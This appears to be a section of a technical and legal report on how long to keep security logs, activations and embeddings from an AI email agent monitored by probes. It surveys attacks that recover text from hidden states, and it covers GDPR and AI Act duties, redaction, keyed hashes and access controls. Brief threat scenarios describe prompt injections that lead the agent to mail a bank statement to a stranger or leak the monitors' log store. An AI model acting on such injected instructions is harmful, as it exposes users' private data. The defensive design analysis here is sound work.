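Nikolaou and colleagues assumed an attacker with the model's weights and one layer's activations for every token. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), a follow-up on GPT-2, a small, older model, assumed the same access. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) also tested an attacker who lacks the weights but can collect activations for other texts and train a decoder on them. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) gave a trained decoder only the last token's activation.

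| Researchers | Attacker's access | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Weights, every token | 100 texts of 20 tokens, GPT-2 Small | All recovered exactly |
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Weights, every token | 50 texts of 10 tokens, Mistral 7B and Llama-3.1-8B | All recovered exactly |
| Słowikowski and Majewski | Weights, every token | Web excerpts of 10 tokens, GPT-2 | 66.9–97.5% recovered exactly, depending on the search effort |
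| Dong, Meng and colleagues | Weights, every token | One medical prompt of 4,112 tokens, Llama-3 8B | Token F1 of 86.9% |
| Dong, Meng and colleagues | Trained decoder, every token | Prompts of about 1,000 tokens | Token F1 of 81.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Trained decoder, one token | Wikipedia excerpts of 16 tokens, several models | About half of the tokens |
| Zhao and colleagues | Trained decoder, one token | Excerpts of 128 or 256 tokens, Llama-3.2-3B | Word-overlap score of 0.30 out of 1 |

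Text recovered with errors can still reveal nearly all the important information in the original. In one message about a family dispute, the attack by Dong, Meng and colleagues replaced "friend" with "boyfriend" and added some stray symbols, but the story remained easy to follow. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered content words almost perfectly, and most of their errors were on common function words. Their method could also be used to detect failed recoveries without the original text.

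Attacks that need a model's weights are easier against companies that host open models, because anyone can download those weights. These companies are also the most able to store activations. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) also reports nearly perfect recovery of text on several open models. Private fine-tuning gives only partial protection. Dong, Meng and colleagues attacked a medical version of Llama-3 using an imitation built from the public model, and reached a token F1 of at most 43% on mental-health messages. A trained decoder, which doesn't need the weights, did much better on similar texts but could not produce meaningful text for coding prompts unlike its training data.

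The time needed to recover text also gives some protection. Nikolaou and colleagues took about nine minutes on average to recover 10 tokens exactly from Llama-3.1-8B. At that rate, a run of 32,000 tokens would take one processor about 20 days. Decoding a whole archive would be impractical, but an attacker interested in one executive's mailbox might well accept the delay.

Storing a single activation is much safer. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, recovery of the exact wording declined as texts grew longer, but recovery of the topic declined less, still scoring at least 0.68 out of 1 at 256 tokens. On short clinical summaries, the decoder often recovered the general subject but invented details, such as an implausible body-mass index. An agent's context is usually far longer than 256 tokens, so someone who stole one activation from the invoice run would probably learn that it involved invoices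 and a bank statement, but not the account numbers. Ten activations from one run might reveal more than one does, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test that. The owner of a stored activation can also use it to train new probes for purposes other than security, such as detecting whether employees write about their health.

Agents that search a mailbox by meaning often store embeddings, which are vectors computed for whole passages, and these can also reveal the original text. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) reports that vec2text, an attack from 2023, recovered 92% of 32-token inputs exactly in its strongest setting. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), all the reconstruction attacks it surveys need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. A team that stores a text log next to the matching embeddings creates such pairs.

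One possible attacker that Dong, Meng and colleagues consider is a safety auditor who has permission to read activations and secretly keeps them to decode later. Their paper links to TaskTracker's code for recording activations. They tested rounding, noise and two other defences, and none stopped the attack without badly damaging the model's output. Adding noise only to the stored copy would not affect the agent, but it would make the copy less useful for training probes.

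Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that stored activations should carry the same data-protection duties as the text, though their conclusion has no legal force. They note the Hamburg data-protection commissioner's argument that a model's weights are not personal data, but that argument concerns what a model retains from training, not the activations it computes for a user's email. Their conclusion seems right when activations are stored for every token. When only a single activation is stored, the run number stored beside it is usually a better reason to apply those duties.

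### Data protection and record-keeping

Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a team may collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as it needs it. The law doesn't set a fixed number of days. The team must also protect the data, and Article 32 lists encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) among the possible measures. Network security is a legitimate reason to process data, so the GDPR doesn't forbid a security log, but the team has to justify what it records and how long it keeps the data.

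The GDPR also gives the team a reason to keep records. If the invoice agent sends the bank statement to a stranger, that is a personal data breach. The company normally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The notice should describe the kinds of data and roughly how many people the breach affects, which the company may be unable to do if it has deleted the log.

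The EU's AI Act requires records more directly, but only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system's operation. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both articles allow a different period where EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

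These duties don't apply yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in sensitive fields such as employment, education and access to essential services;
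- **2 August 2028** for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example.

Under the AI Act, an agent that lists amounts due is very unlikely to count as high-risk, but one that reads job applications in the same mailbox and ranks the candidates probably would, because recruitment is one of the listed uses. For most email agents, the Act therefore gives no reason to keep logs for six months, and the team has to base its retention period on its own security needs.

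The two laws conflict less than they seem to, even for a high-risk agent. Article 12 requires a record of events, but generally not the full text of every email. A log could meet this requirement by recording the tool, the time, the kind of recipient and the result of each check, though a regulator might expect more for a particular system. The article does not require storing activations.

### What each safeguard costs an investigator

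**Discarding activations.** The software can compute the probe's score in memory, save the score, and discard the activations. An investigator loses little as long as the team can recompute the activations from the text log. If the text is deleted too, nobody can test a new probe on that run or check why the old one raised an alarm. Storing both the activations and the text for every run saves some computing time but creates a second way for the same text to leak.

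Redaction software can replace names and account numbers with labels such as "person 1". If it uses the same label throughout a run, an investigator can still follow the bank statement from the file search to the outgoing email. However, redaction can remove evidence such as the attacker's address, which looks like personal data but is also the most useful fact in the log. Some detectors also need the original text. DriftNet checks recipients against the user's contacts, and Wang and Zhang's word-matching method compares arguments with earlier outputs. The software should run such checks first, store the results and then redact. It will still miss some identifying details, such as a person's job and town.

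**Keyed hashes.** A plain hash of an email address gives weak protection, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for a match. A keyed hash also depends on a secret key $k$:

$$t = \mathrm{HMAC}_k(\text{address})$$

An investigator with the key can check whether any other agent wrote to the attacker's address, while a thief with only the log can't. But nobody can read the address back from $t$ to warn its owner. An attacker's address that differs from the accountant's by one letter produces a different hash, so the software should look for such near-matches before hashing. Changing the key every month limits how much a stolen key reveals, but attacks on 31 October and 1 November that used the same address would then seem to have different recipients. Under the GDPR, the hashed addresses are still personal data for whoever holds the key.

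A team could delete ordinary runs after 30 days and keep those with an alarm for a year. At 10,000 runs a day, the 30-day store would contain 300,000 runs. If 9.6% of harmless runs raise a false alarm, as in the earlier example, the team would keep about 960 extra runs a day for the full year. This would add roughly 322,000 runs to the store, more than doubling its size. If a second check cleared 99% of the alarms first, the addition would be about 3,200 runs. However, the team would still lose the logs of attacks that the monitor missed after 30 days. For example, if an email planted an injection that stayed in an agent's memory for six weeks before acting, the record of that email would already be gone.

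Encryption protects stored data if someone steals the disk, but not if someone steals an investigator's password. It can also let the team delete a run from a log secured by a chain of hashes, which removing an entry would break. The software encrypts each run with its own key and builds the chain from the encrypted entries. The team can then delete a run by destroying its key, which makes the run unreadable but keeps the chain valid. Losing a key by accident also makes its run unreadable.

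A company can restrict access to full logs by requiring two people to approve each reading and recording who opened the log. This slows an urgent investigation, perhaps by hours at night or on weekends, but loses no evidence. The rule has to cover agents as well, because if an invoice-processing agent can search the log store, an injection could make it send out everything the monitors have collected.

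A reasonable default for the invoice agent would be to keep a redacted log with keyed hashes for some weeks and an encrypted full copy for a few days, or longer if a second check confirms an alarm. The team would keep activations only for test runs with invented data. The main drawback would be that the team couldn't fully investigate slow attacks that nobody notices until the full copy is gone.

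### Promises to keep nothing

Some model providers agree not to keep business customers' prompts and answers. A provider can still run a probe under such an agreement, because the probe needs only the activations that exist while the model runs. But if the probe raises an alarm, the provider can't examine the flagged text afterwards to check whether the alarm was correct, or use the case to improve the probe.

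An exception for flagged traffic would also let the provider keep every harmless run that triggers a false alarm, which is nearly a tenth of harmless runs in the example above. A second check would reduce that share, but the customer should know the false-alarm rate before accepting the exception. The contract should also specify whether scores count as retained data, because a score stored with a customer number and a time reveals when that customer's agent probably read an attack.

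The contract also has to cover temporary copies. Serving software can cache intermediate results from a prompt to avoid repeating work. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites attacks that reconstructed prompts from such caches, and concludes from these and similar attacks that protecting the input text alone doesn't protect everything a model derives from it.

The simplest solution is for the provider to send the customer the alarm with the model's reply, then delete its own copy of the alarm. The customer's software already has the email and the tool call, so it can pause the call and apply the customer's own rules about what to keep. The customer then has to investigate the alarm, and may lack the staff and expertise to do so.

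### Agents in an employee's mailbox

When an employer runs the agent, a security log can show how an employee works, because it records when they made each request, which emails the agent opened and how long the tasks took. Work mailboxes also contain messages from doctors, relatives and trade unions. A manager who opens the log to investigate an injection could read all of this.

In a 2017 joint opinion on data processing at work, the EU's data-protection authorities warned that employees can rarely give valid consent, because they depend on the employer and may fear the consequences of refusing. They also advised employers to focus more on preventing misuse than on detecting it. For an email agent, this favours blocking emails to unapproved recipients over storing every message for later review.

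The European Court of Human Rights found in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017) that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an employee whose company had read his private messages on a work account. Romania's courts had not established whether the company had told him in advance that it might monitor his messages, and had not properly considered how far the intrusion went or whether a milder measure would have worked.

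An employer should tell staff what the agent records, who can read it and for how long, and should bar managers from using the log to judge performance. Using the log that way could also make the system high-risk under the AI Act, which lists AI that monitors and evaluates workers among its high-risk uses. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 26 will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.
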